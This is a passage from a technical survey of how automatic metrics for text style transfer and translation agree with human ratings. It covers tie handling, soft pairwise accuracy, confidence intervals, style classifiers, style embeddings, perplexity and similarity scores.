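z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

Here s stands for the systems' human scores, and a system is discarded if its z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Suppose seven systems score 20, 60, 62, 63, 65, 66 and 68. The median is 63 and the median distance from it is 3, so the MAD is 1.483 × 3 = 4.45. The worst system has a z of −9.7 and is discarded. An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would have kept it, because its value is only −2.2.

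Mathur and colleagues look for outlier systems using only the human scores. Also removing systems with unusual proxy scores could delete the proxy's worst errors and make it look better than it is.

### Ties

People often give two outputs the same score, especially when both are good. In the 2022 WMT data, professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and the score depended on the number and severity of those errors. Deutsch and colleagues found that 53% of the English–German pairs they compared were tied, mostly because neither translation had errors.

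Kendall's τ gives no credit for recognising a tie. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One proxy gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which puts one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which assigns different scores to all six pairs that are tied in the human scores. The two proxies have almost equal τ-b values, at 0.78 and 0.77.

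Ties can also inflate a proxy's τ-b. If a proxy gives every output for a text the same score, calculating τ-b requires dividing by zero, and researchers usually leave that text out of the average. A proxy can therefore improve its result by giving tied scores on the texts where it would otherwise do worst. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one proxy's scores into a few broad bands, and its τ-b rose by a large margin even though the rounding discarded information. In the 2022 results, a proxy called MaTESe had a τ-b of 0.281 averaged over 773 texts, ahead of Metric-X with 0.270 over 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296.

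Their repair is a pairwise accuracy that counts correctly predicted ties:

accuracy = (concordant pairs + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

By this measure, the two proxies in the example score 93% and 60%. The measure is never undefined, so every text counts. But many proxies return long decimals and so almost never give exact ties, which puts them at a disadvantage against an LLM judge that answers in whole numbers.

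Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration. They treat two proxy scores as tied if they differ by less than a margin, and choose the margin that gives the highest accuracy on the test data. Suppose people give three outputs 4, 4 and 2, and the proxy gives them 0.81, 0.79 and 0.40. The proxy orders two pairs correctly but misses the tie. With a margin of 0.05, the proxy gets all three pairs right.

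The choice of measure changed the ranking of 18 proxies on the 2022 English–German data. An LLM judge based on GPT-4 came first by τ-b, fifteenth by an older WMT version of τ that counts every tie in the proxy's scores as an error, and sixth by a newer measure, accuracy with tie calibration. Even a dummy proxy that gave every pair a tie scored 53.4% on the newer measure, while the best real proxy scored 60.5%.

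The margin doesn't always transfer to new data. The best margin for Chinese–English in 2021 worked poorly in 2022, perhaps because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. Margins can also produce inconsistent ties. With a margin of 0.15, scores of 0.1 and 0.2 are tied, and so are 0.2 and 0.3, but 0.1 and 0.3 are not.

Two translations without errors can plausibly be tied, but two style-transfer rewrites that both score 3 for formality may differ by less than a five-point scale can record. Gao and colleagues object to rewarding ties on coarse scales for this reason. In the six-output example, the tie between A's third output and B's first may well result from the coarse scale.

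### Giving credit for uncertainty

Pairwise accuracy at the system level gives every pair of systems equal weight, even if people could barely tell the two systems apart. Mathur and colleagues compared human ratings with BLEU scores on 1,362 pairs of systems. People found one system better in half of the pairs where BLEU showed no significant difference, and found no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs where BLEU scores differed by 3 to 5 points.

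*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) proposes soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, this measure compares how strongly the human ratings favour one system with how strongly the proxy's scores do.

The calculation uses a paired permutation test. If two systems were equally good, it would not matter which one produced which output. So the researchers randomly swap the two systems' scores on some of the texts, recalculate the difference between the averages, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the first system's advantage is at least as large as it was before any swaps. A p-value near 0 is strong evidence for the first system, one near 1 is strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 is no evidence either way.

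The six outputs allow eight arrangements, because A's and B's scores can be either swapped or kept on each of the three texts. B scores 2 points higher than A on every text, and only the original arrangement gives an average advantage that large. The p-value for B over A is therefore 1/8, or 0.125, and the proxy's scores give the same value. This is the smallest p-value three texts can produce, however much better B is.

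The credit for a pair is 1 − |p(human) − p(proxy)|, and soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs.

| p from human ratings | p from proxy | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

Soft credit also separates proxies more finely. The English–German data from 2022 had 14 systems and therefore 91 pairs, so ordinary pairwise accuracy could take only 92 values. The 21 proxies shared 11 values, and five proxies had the same one. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each of the 21 a different value. There were also 163 significant differences between proxies with soft pairwise accuracy, compared with 108 with the ordinary version.

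These advantages shrink as the number of texts grows. With enough texts, even a trivial difference between two systems becomes statistically significant, so the p-values move towards 0 or 1 and soft pairwise accuracy approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy.

### What the translation competitions use now

According to Thompson and colleagues, WMT measured system-level agreement with Spearman's ρ until 2013, then with Pearson's r until 2020, and then with pairwise accuracy. Pearson's r replaced Spearman's ρ partly because ρ penalises a swap of two nearly equal systems as heavily as a swap of two very different ones. Pairwise accuracy removed the influence that outliers have on r but, like ρ, ignores the size of the differences between systems.

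WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used it again for whole systems, and used accuracy with tie calibration, grouped by item, for single segments. LLM-based proxies did best at ranking systems, but three older proxies that compare a translation with a reference text did better on single segments. The organisers called this surprising and could not fully explain it.

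The description of the 2026 competition, WMT26 (2026), again stated that correlations with human ratings would be calculated for segments and systems, but not which coefficients would be used. WMT26 also added a task in which proxies must identify which segments contain no errors. This task uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's r for two sets of yes-or-no labels. For the labels in the six-output example, it would be 0.71. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a competition for proxies that score translated speech, uses an older measure, τ-b, for segments.

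### Which measure is most stable?

Gao and colleagues compared 12 measures of agreement, each combining one of three correlation coefficients (r, ρ or τ-b) with one of four ways of grouping the scores (pooled, by item, by system or system averages). They used 32 proxies and 30 sets of human ratings from five kinds of text generation. On a set of rated summaries, no two of the 12 measures ranked the proxies identically, and changing the grouping usually mattered more than changing the coefficient.

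The first test was how well each correlation measure could tell two proxies apart, based on the average p-value over all pairs of proxies. The second was whether two random halves of the source texts gave the same ranking of proxies, repeated over 1,000 splits. Pooled Pearson's r did best on both tests, with an average p-value of 0.107 and an average τ of 0.774 between the two rankings. For τ-b on system averages, the values were 0.381 and 0.486.

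This is evidence of stability, but a stable measure can still be the wrong one. Pooling treats every output as a separate point, whereas these datasets had only 5 to 16 systems, so a pooled correlation will vary less. If the pattern in the six-output example continued over thousands of texts, the pooled r would be stable but still not show that the proxy ranked each system's outputs backwards. The proxy's intended use should determine the grouping, and stability can then help to choose the coefficient.

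The number of possible scores can also affect the comparison. An LLM judge that answers once on a scale from 1 to 5 can give only five scores, while the average of ten answers can take 41 values. Gao and colleagues found that averaging raised an LLM judge's Pearson and Spearman correlations for single outputs but hardly changed τ-b or the system-level measures.

### How precise is a correlation?

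A correlation from a sample is only an estimate. The standard confidence interval for Pearson's r uses Fisher's transformation, which converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 95% interval is z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of points. The inverse formula converts both ends back to correlations.

| Observed r | 10 points | 100 points | 1,000 points |
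|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.41 to 0.78 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 to 0.92 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

With 100 rated outputs, an observed correlation of 0.5 could come from a fairly weak proxy or a fairly good one. Rating 1,000 outputs makes the confidence interval about a third as wide, because its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outputs.

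The formula assumes independent points. If ten systems each rewrite the same 100 texts, there are 1,000 outputs but only 100 source texts, and outputs from the same source tend to resemble each other. The real uncertainty is therefore usually larger than the figure in the last column. A bootstrap can account for this. The researcher draws 100 source texts at random with replacement, keeps all ten outputs of each, and recalculates the correlation. After repeating this, say, 1,000 times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the correlations as the interval.

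At the system level, each system is one point, however many of its outputs people rated, which is why the table has a column for 10 points. More ratings make each system's average more accurate but don't add points. In the German–English data, Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for groups of four systems with neighbouring ranks. BLEU had a correlation of −1 for the top four systems and 1 for those ranked second to fifth, although the two groups had three systems in common.

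Agreement on the order of a few systems can be weak evidence for a proxy, because the proxy could match the human order by chance. A proxy that ranked systems at random would match it one time in six for three systems, one in 24 for four, and one in 120 for five. The evidence is weaker still when the systems are nearly equal, because the human order may itself be due to chance.

### Does one proxy beat another?

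Suppose one proxy has a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings and another has 0.40, both on the same 100 outputs. Two separate confidence intervals are a poor way to compare them. Both correlations use the same human ratings, so an unusual sample may raise or lower both together. The Williams test takes this into account. If r₁ and r₂ are the proxies' correlations with human ratings, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, then

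K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ((r₁ + r₂)²/4)(1 − r₁₂)³ ) ]

The researcher compares t to a t-distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. If the two proxies correlate with each other at 0.8, t is 1.80 and the p-value is about 0.08. If they correlate at 0.2, t is 0.92 and the p-value is about 0.36. The same difference of 0.10 is stronger evidence when the proxies are strongly correlated, because chance then tends to produce smaller differences between them. With 1,000 outputs, the difference would be significant in both cases.

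The Williams test applies to Pearson's r and assumes roughly normal data with independent points, while a bootstrap works for any measure of agreement. The researcher resamples the source texts as before, calculates both correlations on each sample and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, one proxy is probably better.

A permutation test can also compare two proxies, and Gao and colleagues used one with every measure in their study. The test repeatedly swaps the two proxies' scores on randomly chosen outputs and recalculates the difference between their correlations with human judgements. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which this difference is larger in absolute value than the observed one. Both proxies need to be on a common scale first, or a swap could mix a perplexity of 80 with cosines between 0 and 1.

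None of these tests protects against trying many proxies and reporting the best one. The 32 proxies in the study by Gao and colleagues form 496 pairs. If all the proxies were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 25 significant differences on average.

### Why there is no universal "good" correlation

The value of a correlation depends on the measure and grouping, as the six outputs show, and also on the people and texts in the sample. It falls when raters are noisy and rises when the texts vary widely in quality. Fixed limits for "weak", "moderate" and "strong" therefore don't apply everywhere, though researchers sometimes use them as if they did. Mathur and colleagues note that BLEU changed little between 2006 and 2016, yet its correlation with human ratings of English–German translations was different every year. The translation systems had changed,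 and BLEU tended to score the rule-based ones, which were strong in the early years, too low.

Jangra and de Wynter object that a correlation has no reference point for human agreement, so it is hard to compare across tasks, groups of raters or datasets. Researchers can supply reference points from the same data. For a lower one, they can score a trivial proxy, such as output length or the dummy that called every pair a tie. An accuracy of 60.5%, for example, is 7.1 percentage points above that dummy's 53.4%.

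*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) recommends estimating the best pairwise accuracy that any proxy could reach, since noisy ratings will sometimes put two systems in the wrong order. Lavie and colleagues had two human ratings for most of their translations, so they could score one set against the other as if it came from a proxy. A proxy would have to match that score to replace a second rater, though the score is not a strict upper limit, as Uto showed for essays.

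## Do style classifiers and fluency scores agree with people?

Evaluators usually score style strength with a classifier and fluency with perplexity. Classifier scores have mostly correlated moderately with human ratings of single outputs. Perplexity has correlated more weakly with human ratings of fluency, and almost not at all on outputs from large language models.

### Four ways to score style

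The simplest style score for a system is the share of its outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style. With a threshold of 0.5, the toy formality classifier counts two of the three outputs for the train message as formal, so the score is 67%. Evaluators can also score each output by the probability the classifier gives to the target style, often called the classifier's confidence.

A regressor predicts a rating instead of a label. It learns from texts that people have rated on a scale, so it can learn to tell slightly formal text from very formal text. One training set for formality has about 5,000 English sentences rated from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal).

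The fourth method measures how much the style has changed by comparing the classifier's probabilities for the source and the output. The table shows the scores from all four methods for the train message. The regressor's scores are invented, and the others come from the toy classifier.

| Output | Label | Confidence | Regressor | Change from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Informal | 0.08 | −2.0 | 0 |
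| Faithful rewrite | Formal | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| Altered rewrite | Formal | 0.98 | 2.5 | 0.90 |

### Measuring the change in style

The last column uses Mir and colleagues' direction-corrected Earth Mover's Distance. The ordinary Earth Mover's Distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. It works with any number of styles.

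The classifier gives the source message a probability of 0.92 of being informal and 0.08 of being formal. For the faithful rewrite, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65. Changing the first pair into the second requires moving 0.57 of the probability from "informal" to "formal". The distance between the two styles is 1, so the result is 0.57.

This distance is the same whichever way the style moves. Suppose a system returned "yo, train died, there at 6ish", and its probability of being formal was 0.03. The distance from the source would be 0.05, even though the message had become less formal. Mir and colleagues give such a change a negative score, here −0.05. For two styles, the whole measure reduces to

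score = p(output) − p(source)

where p is the probability of the target style. If every source had the same p, this score would differ from the confidence only by a constant, and the two would correlate equally well with human ratings. They come apart when some sources already show part of the target style. An output at 0.98 scores 0.90 if its source was at 0.08, but only 0.38 if its source was at 0.60. The measure therefore suits the question of how much the style changed, which Mir and colleagues put to their raters, better than the question of how formal the output is.

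They tested it in 2019 with two classifiers on the Yelp rewrites their raters had judged. With fastText, the average Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.516 for the usual target-style scores and 0.543 for the new measure. With TextCNN, the average rose from 0.537 to 0.558. Almost all the gain came from one system, which deletes style words and fills the gaps using retrieved text. Its correlations rose by 0.069 and 0.058, while those of the other two systems rose by 0.007 at most. The correction may therefore help with only some kinds of system.

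### Sentiment and toxicity in three languages

The systems in that test dated from 2017 and 2018. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used outputs from newer models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It covered sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali, and detoxification (rewriting toxic text to make it non-toxic) in English and Hindi. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of style.

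| Score | English sentiment | Hindi sentiment | Bengali sentiment | English toxicity | Hindi toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier label | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Classifier confidence | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Earth Mover's Distance | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Confidence was only slightly better than the label. The Earth Mover's Distance did worse than the label in four of the five settings. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average, had the highest correlation in every column.

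The contrast between Earth Mover's Distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence is odd. If both use a classifier's two probabilities, both grow as an output moves away from its source, so they should rank the outputs for a given source in the same order. Mukherjee and colleagues describe no correction for direction in their Earth Mover's Distance, but Jensen–Shannon divergence has none either. Their result is therefore weak evidence against Earth Mover's Distance with the correction.

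Which measure agrees better with people also depends on the correlation coefficient. For English sentiment, Jensen–Shannon divergence has a higher Pearson's r than the plain label (0.67 versus 0.51) but a lower Spearman's ρ (0.40 versus 0.49). A prompted GPT-4 agreed with people better than any of these scores, with Pearson correlations of 0.74 to 0.92.

### Classifiers against regressors

Formality is more a matter of degree than sentiment usually is, so it is a natural test for regressors. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied it in English, Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian. Five systems per language had made informal sentences more formal, and crowd workers had rated 500 of the outputs in each language from −3 to 3.

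The researchers trained a classifier on about 105,000 pairs of informal and formal English sentences, and a regressor on the 5,000 rated sentences. Both started from XLM-R, a language model already trained on text in 100 languages, so the researchers could apply them to the other three languages without further training.

| Language | Classifier: F1 on human-written sentences | Regressor: Spearman's ρ on system outputs |
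|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| French | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Italian | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Briakou and colleagues found that a formality classifier did very well on human-written sentences. On system outputs, it did well with very formal and very informal sentences but got worse towards the middle of the scale, where most outputs were. It also labelled too many outputs as formal in the three languages other than English. They recommended using regressors instead.

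Machine-translating the English training sentences into the other languages lowered the regressor's correlations by 0.06 to 0.09, and machine-translating the outputs into English lowered them by 0.10 to 0.15. One likely reason is that machine translation tends to make text more formal.

The two columns of the table measure different things, so they do not show that the regressor agreed better with people than the classifier did. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* made that comparison in 2022. Eight systems each rewrote 80 English sentences, half from informal to formal and half the other way, and two people rated each of the 640 outputs from 0 to 100. The researchers built three scores on BERT, another language model. One was a classifier trained on the corpus of sentence pairs. The other two were trained on the same set of about 5,000 rated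 sentences. One was a regressor, and the other was a classifier that used the ratings reduced to two labels.

| Score | System level (Pearson's r) | Segment level (version of Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on sentence pairs | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Classifier trained on rated sentences | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Regressor trained on rated sentences | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The regressor had no advantage here, even over the classifier trained on the same ratings. Its agreement with people also fell the most when the researchers compared only the best systems. The system-level figures are high but come from only eight systems.

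Noise in the ratings accounts for part of the gap between the classifier and people. The two raters' style scores correlated at 0.52. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of two such ratings has a reliability of 0.68, so even a perfect proxy would be expected to correlate with it at only 0.83. The classifier trained on sentence pairs had a segment-level Pearson correlation of 0.67, which would be about 0.81 if the ratings had no error.

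The two studies support testing a classifier on system outputs before using it, but they don't show whether a regressor is better. That may depend on the training data. In the 2022 study, the sentence pairs came from the same corpus as the test sentences and far outnumbered the rated sentences.

### Why an accurate classifier can misjudge outputs

Developers normally test a classifier on held-out text, which is labelled text kept out of training but usually taken from the same corpus. High accuracy on it shows that the classifier can sort similar human-written text, but a style-transfer system may produce sentences of a kind that the corpus hardly contains. For example, "I'll be there at about six" is close to neutral, but a classifier with only two labels has to label it either formal or informal.

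Briakou and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on formality transfer. Most used a binary classifier, typically with a held-out accuracy of 80% to 90%. Where a paper also reported human ratings, the system with the highest classifier score differed from the one people rated highest more than half of the time.

A classifier can also reach high accuracy by relying on a few words. The toy classifier would give the words "apologies", "owing", "shall" and "approximately" alone, in any order, the same 0.98 as the whole altered rewrite. Neural classifiers take context into account, but single words can still strongly affect their scores. Mir and colleagues pointed out that the same word may or may not express a style, as with "dog" in "That is a man with a dog" and "That man is a dog".

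Topic causes a similar problem when the two sets of training texts differ in subject as well as style. Fu and colleagues, for example, took one style from the titles of scientific papers and the other from news headlines. A classifier could separate these by scientific vocabulary and then give a low score to a good headline about a scientific result. Training on pairs of sentences with the same meaning reduces this risk because both styles then cover the same topics.

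Finally, the classifier and the systems it grades may have learned from the same data. In English formality research, developers commonly trained both on one corpus of sentence pairs. If formal sentences in that corpus often begin with "I believe", a system could learn to add the phrase and the classifier could learn to score it as formal, whether or not readers agree. The 2022 results show no clear harm from this, since the classifier trained on the shared corpus agreed best with people, but the test could not separate harm from the benefit of familiar text. The risk is greater when developers use the classifier as a training target.

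Held-out accuracy can also make a score look worse than it is. In the 2022 study, the classifier trained on sentence pairs labelled 94.4% of test sentences correctly, and the one trained on ratings only 58.6%, but their segment-level τ values were close, at 0.42 and 0.39. Accuracy depends on where a classifier draws the boundary between formal and informal, and a classifier with a badly placed boundary can still put outputs in roughly the right order. The classifier trained on ratings had a much lower Pearson's r (0.33 against 0.67), so its scores would be a poor guide to how much outputs differ in formality.

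### Style embeddings

A classifier needs labelled examples of each style, which rarely exist for the style of one particular person. A style embedding avoids this need. Like a sentence embedding, it turns a text into a vector, but it is trained to place texts with similar style close together even when their content differs. A typical training step takes two texts that share a style and one that does not, then adjusts the encoder to bring the matching vectors closer together and push the other one away. An evaluator can then take the cosine between the vectors of an output and a sample of the target style.

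General-purpose embeddings are a poor measure of style. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of chatbot responses for similarity of meaning and similarity of form. The cosine similarity from a general embedding had a Spearman correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings but only 0.140 with the form ratings, which was not significant. Visible layout features tracked the form ratings much more closely. For example, whether both responses used lists correlated with the form ratings at 0.590.

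Dedicated style embeddings do better on some tasks than on others. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, StyleDistance and an embedding by Wegmann and others, on picking which of two candidate texts was closer in style to a sample. The 636 cases came from eight kinds of writing, including emails, news and song lyrics, and the researchers made three versions of each case. The table shows the share of correct choices, where guessing would give 0.50.

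| Proxy | Different kinds of writing | Different authors, same kind of writing | Model outputs with and without a style sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wegmann | 0.910 | 0.670 | 0.558 |
| StyleDistance | 0.926 | 0.665 | 0.575 |
| BLEU | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 |

In the last column, one language model answered the same request twice, once with a sample of the author's writing and once without. This version most resembles real use, but the style embeddings performed closest to chance on it, and even BLEU did better. The average gap between StyleDistance's two cosines shrank from 0.19 in the first version to 0.01 in the last.

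These tests used known labels instead of human ratings. In the last column, the output counted as correct is the one for which the model had a style sample. The model may have failed to imitate that sample, so a style embedding that showed no difference could sometimes have been accurate.

Jangra and de Wynter later compared the same two embeddings with human ratings of style on about 200 English rewrites. The Spearman correlations were −0.23 for Wegmann's and −0.26 for StyleDistance. They used cosine distance, which falls as similarity rises, so the negative correlations indicate weak agreement with the human ratings.

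They also fitted each proxy's scores to the human ratings and measured how well the fitted scores predicted new ratings. On their scale, 0 is no better than always predicting the average rating, and 1 matches a typical human rater. Wegmann's embedding scored 0.02 and StyleDistance 0.03. Low scores weren't limited to style embeddings, though. LaBSE, a general multilingual embedding, scored 0.00 on English style. English was the hardest language for proxies in general, where raters agreed closely and their ratings varied little.

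Results varied widely across other languages. The multilingual style embedding mStyleRepr scored 0.86 in Japanese and 0.72 in Greek, but 0.18 in French. Before the fitting, its average correlation with the style ratings was only 0.01, so an evaluator without human ratings in each language could not have relied on it.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared style embeddings on 96 datasets in seven languages, with tasks such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. None was best on every task, so no style embedding stands out as a default. General-purpose embeddings consistently failed.

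Using several style embeddings at once may also add less than it seems. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) found similar patterns of variation in six embeddings, with an almost perfect match between SADIRI and StyleDistance, which is designed to exclude content. This analysis compared how variation was spread over each embedding's dimensions. Two embeddings could match in this way and still differ in which texts they place close together, so they may overlap less in what they measure than the match suggests.

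### Perplexity

In 2019, Mir and colleagues found no significant correlation between the perplexity of single sentences and human ratings of their naturalness. They concluded that perplexity was not an appropriate measure of naturalness.

Two later studies of formality found closer agreement. Briakou and colleagues used KenLM, a simple language model that predicts each word from the four before it, and found Spearman correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 with fluency ratings in the four languages. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* used GPT-2, with separate versions adapted to formal and informal text. For informal-to-formal rewrites, the segment-level τ was 0.52.

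The choice of coefficient may be part of the explanation, because Mir and colleagues used Pearson's r, which a few sentences with very high perplexities can dominate. Their raters also judged naturalness instead of fluency. A better language model can't be the whole explanation, because KenLM is simpler than the neural model that Mir and colleagues used.

The formality results were worse for formal-to-informal rewrites, where τ fell from 0.52 to 0.35 and the system-level correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.65. The 0.65 depends heavily on one of the eight systems, which had an average perplexity of 6,962, while the others ranged from 24 to 205. Perplexity did not help within four of the eight systems, where the absolute Pearson correlation was at most 0.03, although each of these figures comes from only 40 sentences.

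Informal writing is harder for people to judge too, because there are many acceptable ways to be informal. Raters agreed less on the fluency of informal rewrites than of formal ones. The choice of language model also matters more for informal text. Informal sentences by human writers had an average perplexity of 115 under the GPT-2 version adapted to informal text, but 270 under the formal version. An evaluator who used only the formal version would penalise these sentences for being informal.

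Fluency scores also agree poorly with people on newer systems. Mukherjee and colleagues tested two language models, GPT-2 and the multilingual mGPT, each with and without adaptation to the target style. Across the five combinations of task and language, all 20 Pearson correlations with human fluency ratings were at most 0.23 in absolute value, and some were positive while others were negative. For English detoxification, the largest was 0.14.

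One possible reason is that nearly all outputs are now fluent, which limits how closely any automatic measure can agree with human ratings. The results of Mukherjee and colleagues on detoxification fit this explanation, since even GPT-4 reached only 0.16 and 0.17. On sentiment, however, GPT-4 reached 0.37 to 0.43, so those ratings did contain differences that perplexity missed.

### Why the most probable text is not the best text

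The basic problem with treating probability as quality is that the most probable output can be unrealistic. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which practically never occurs but has the lowest perplexity, 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. Real sequences nearly always contain about 40 tails, and a sequence with exactly 40 has a perplexity of 1.96.

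Human writing also contains improbable words, because readers would learn nothing new from a message they could predict completely. The hour in the train message is useful because the reader can't guess it. A system could lower its perplexity by replacing "about six" with "soon", but the text would be less useful and no more fluent. Repetition can also lower perplexity, since a language model often gives a high probability to another repeat of a phrase it has just processed several times.

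In the 2022 formality study, informal sentences by human writers had an average perplexity of 115, while six of the eight systems had lower averages, the lowest being 24. Ranking by perplexity would therefore put those six systems ahead of the human writers. In the formal direction, the human sentences averaged 37, and three systems had lower averages.

A very high perplexity can still be a sign of broken text. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, and Mir and colleagues suggested that a future measure could also take the source's perplexity into account. A rare surname that appears in both the source and the output raises both perplexities, so comparing them would remove some of its effect. This would not fix the problem with informal targets, where the change of style itself changes the probability.

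### Other measures of fluency

An alternative to perplexity uses a language model that can draw on the words on both sides of a gap. The evaluator hides one token at a time, records the probability the model gives it, and combines these probabilities into a "pseudo-likelihood". Briakou and colleagues found that, with XLM-R as the model, this score agreed with people better than perplexity did in all four languages.

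| Score | English | Italian | Brazilian Portuguese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (KenLM) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Pseudo-likelihood (XLM-R) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

With mBERT, an older multilingual model, the pseudo-likelihood had no clear advantage over perplexity. Even with XLM-R, it put only 19 of 40 pairs of systems in the same order as people did, about as many as guessing would. The formality regressor agreed with people on 25. People had ranked the systems overall, on formality, meaning and fluency together, so a pure fluency score could not be expected to match them fully.

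Acceptability classifiers are more direct because they learn from sentences that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. A rare but correct word therefore need not count against a text. Briakou and colleagues did not test such a classifier themselves, but they note that a few formality papers used ones trained on these labels or on ratings of grammar. Those classifiers were trained on English data. Acceptability classifiers, too, are likely to misjudge text that is meant to be informal, because "gonna be there at 6" may be natural in a text message but unacceptable by the standard of the labels.

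Another option is a classifier trained to distinguish human from machine text. Mir and colleagues trained such classifiers on the source texts and outputs of each system, reasoning that a more natural output is more likely to be classified as human. They then counted how often people and the classifier picked the same text, source or output, as more natural. Average agreement was 65.6% for a classifier that used only single words and 66.0% for a neural one. When the human judgements came from five-point ratings instead of direct comparisons, agreement fell to about 57%.

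These results give some support for using style classifiers. But the classifier that uses only single words agrees with people about as often as the neural one, even though it cannot detect a scrambled sentence. Much of the agreement may therefore come from vocabulary that happened to mark the outputs of those older systems.

The method's main assumption has also become weaker, because machine-written text can now seem natural to readers and still contain patterns that a classifier recognises. Other differences between the human and machine texts can also affect the result. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that the conditions under which people and machines produce texts confound the detection of machine-written Russian. A detector's score therefore needs to be checked against human ratings of naturalness, even if the detector is very accurate at identifying machine-written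 text.

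## Does embedding similarity show whether the meaning was kept?

A similarity score measures how alike an output and its source are. On most existing datasets, these scores agree fairly well with human ratings of content preservation. But any change lowers the score, including the change of style that the user asked for, and the agreement can disappear on texts where the style changes a lot but the meaning stays the same.

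### Four kinds of similarity score

The oldest kind of measure counts shared words. BLEU and METEOR, both from machine translation, work this way, though METEOR can also match word stems and synonyms.

BERTScore gives partial credit for similar words. A language model assigns each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For each token in one text, the program finds the token in the other text with the highest cosine, and then it averages these cosines:

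recall = mean of the best cosines for the source tokens

precision = mean of the best cosines for the output tokens

BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, the notes "train broke, six" and "train failed, nine" have cosines of 0.95 for the two uses of "train", 0.70 for "broke" and "failed", and 0.85 for "six" and "nine". If these are the best matches in both directions, precision, recall and BERTScore are all 0.83. The wrong hour ("nine" for "six") lowers the score less than the harmless change of verb. Numbers tend to have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences.

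A sentence embedding represents a whole text as one vector, so the evaluator can compare two texts with a single cosine. BLEURT, a learned score, uses a version of BERT trained partly on human ratings of translations to predict how a person would rate a pair of sentences. This training can make the score sensitive to some small but important differences. However, a good translation should match its reference in style as well as meaning, so training on these ratings does little to make the score ignore a change of style.

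None of these scores depends on the requested style. For a given source and output, BERTScore is the same whether the user wanted a more formal message or an exact copy. The other kinds of score therefore share the weakness of word overlap, which Pauli and colleagues call a logical fault. They accept that a radical change of style may also lose some content, but argue that this loss should count less than a real error.

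The fault also makes the scores easy to game. If a system only adds a few words typical of the target style to the source, its output will score almost as well as an exact copy and may also pass a style classifier.

### Removing the style words first

One possible fix is to remove the style words before comparing the texts. Mir and colleagues had replaced these words with a placeholder for their human raters. For the automatic scores, they tried both using the placeholder and deleting the words. The table shows average correlations with human ratings of content preservation on the Yelp rewrites, ignoring the sign.

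| Score | Style words deleted | Style words masked |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.412 | 0.429 |
| METEOR | 0.447 | 0.448 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.354 | 0.343 |
| Word Mover's Distance | 0.475 | 0.483 |

Word Mover's Distance, which applies Earth Mover's Distance to words, is the least total distance that the words of one text must travel in embedding space to become the words of the other. It had the highest average correlation in both columns, but each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the data do not show whether masking is better than deletion.

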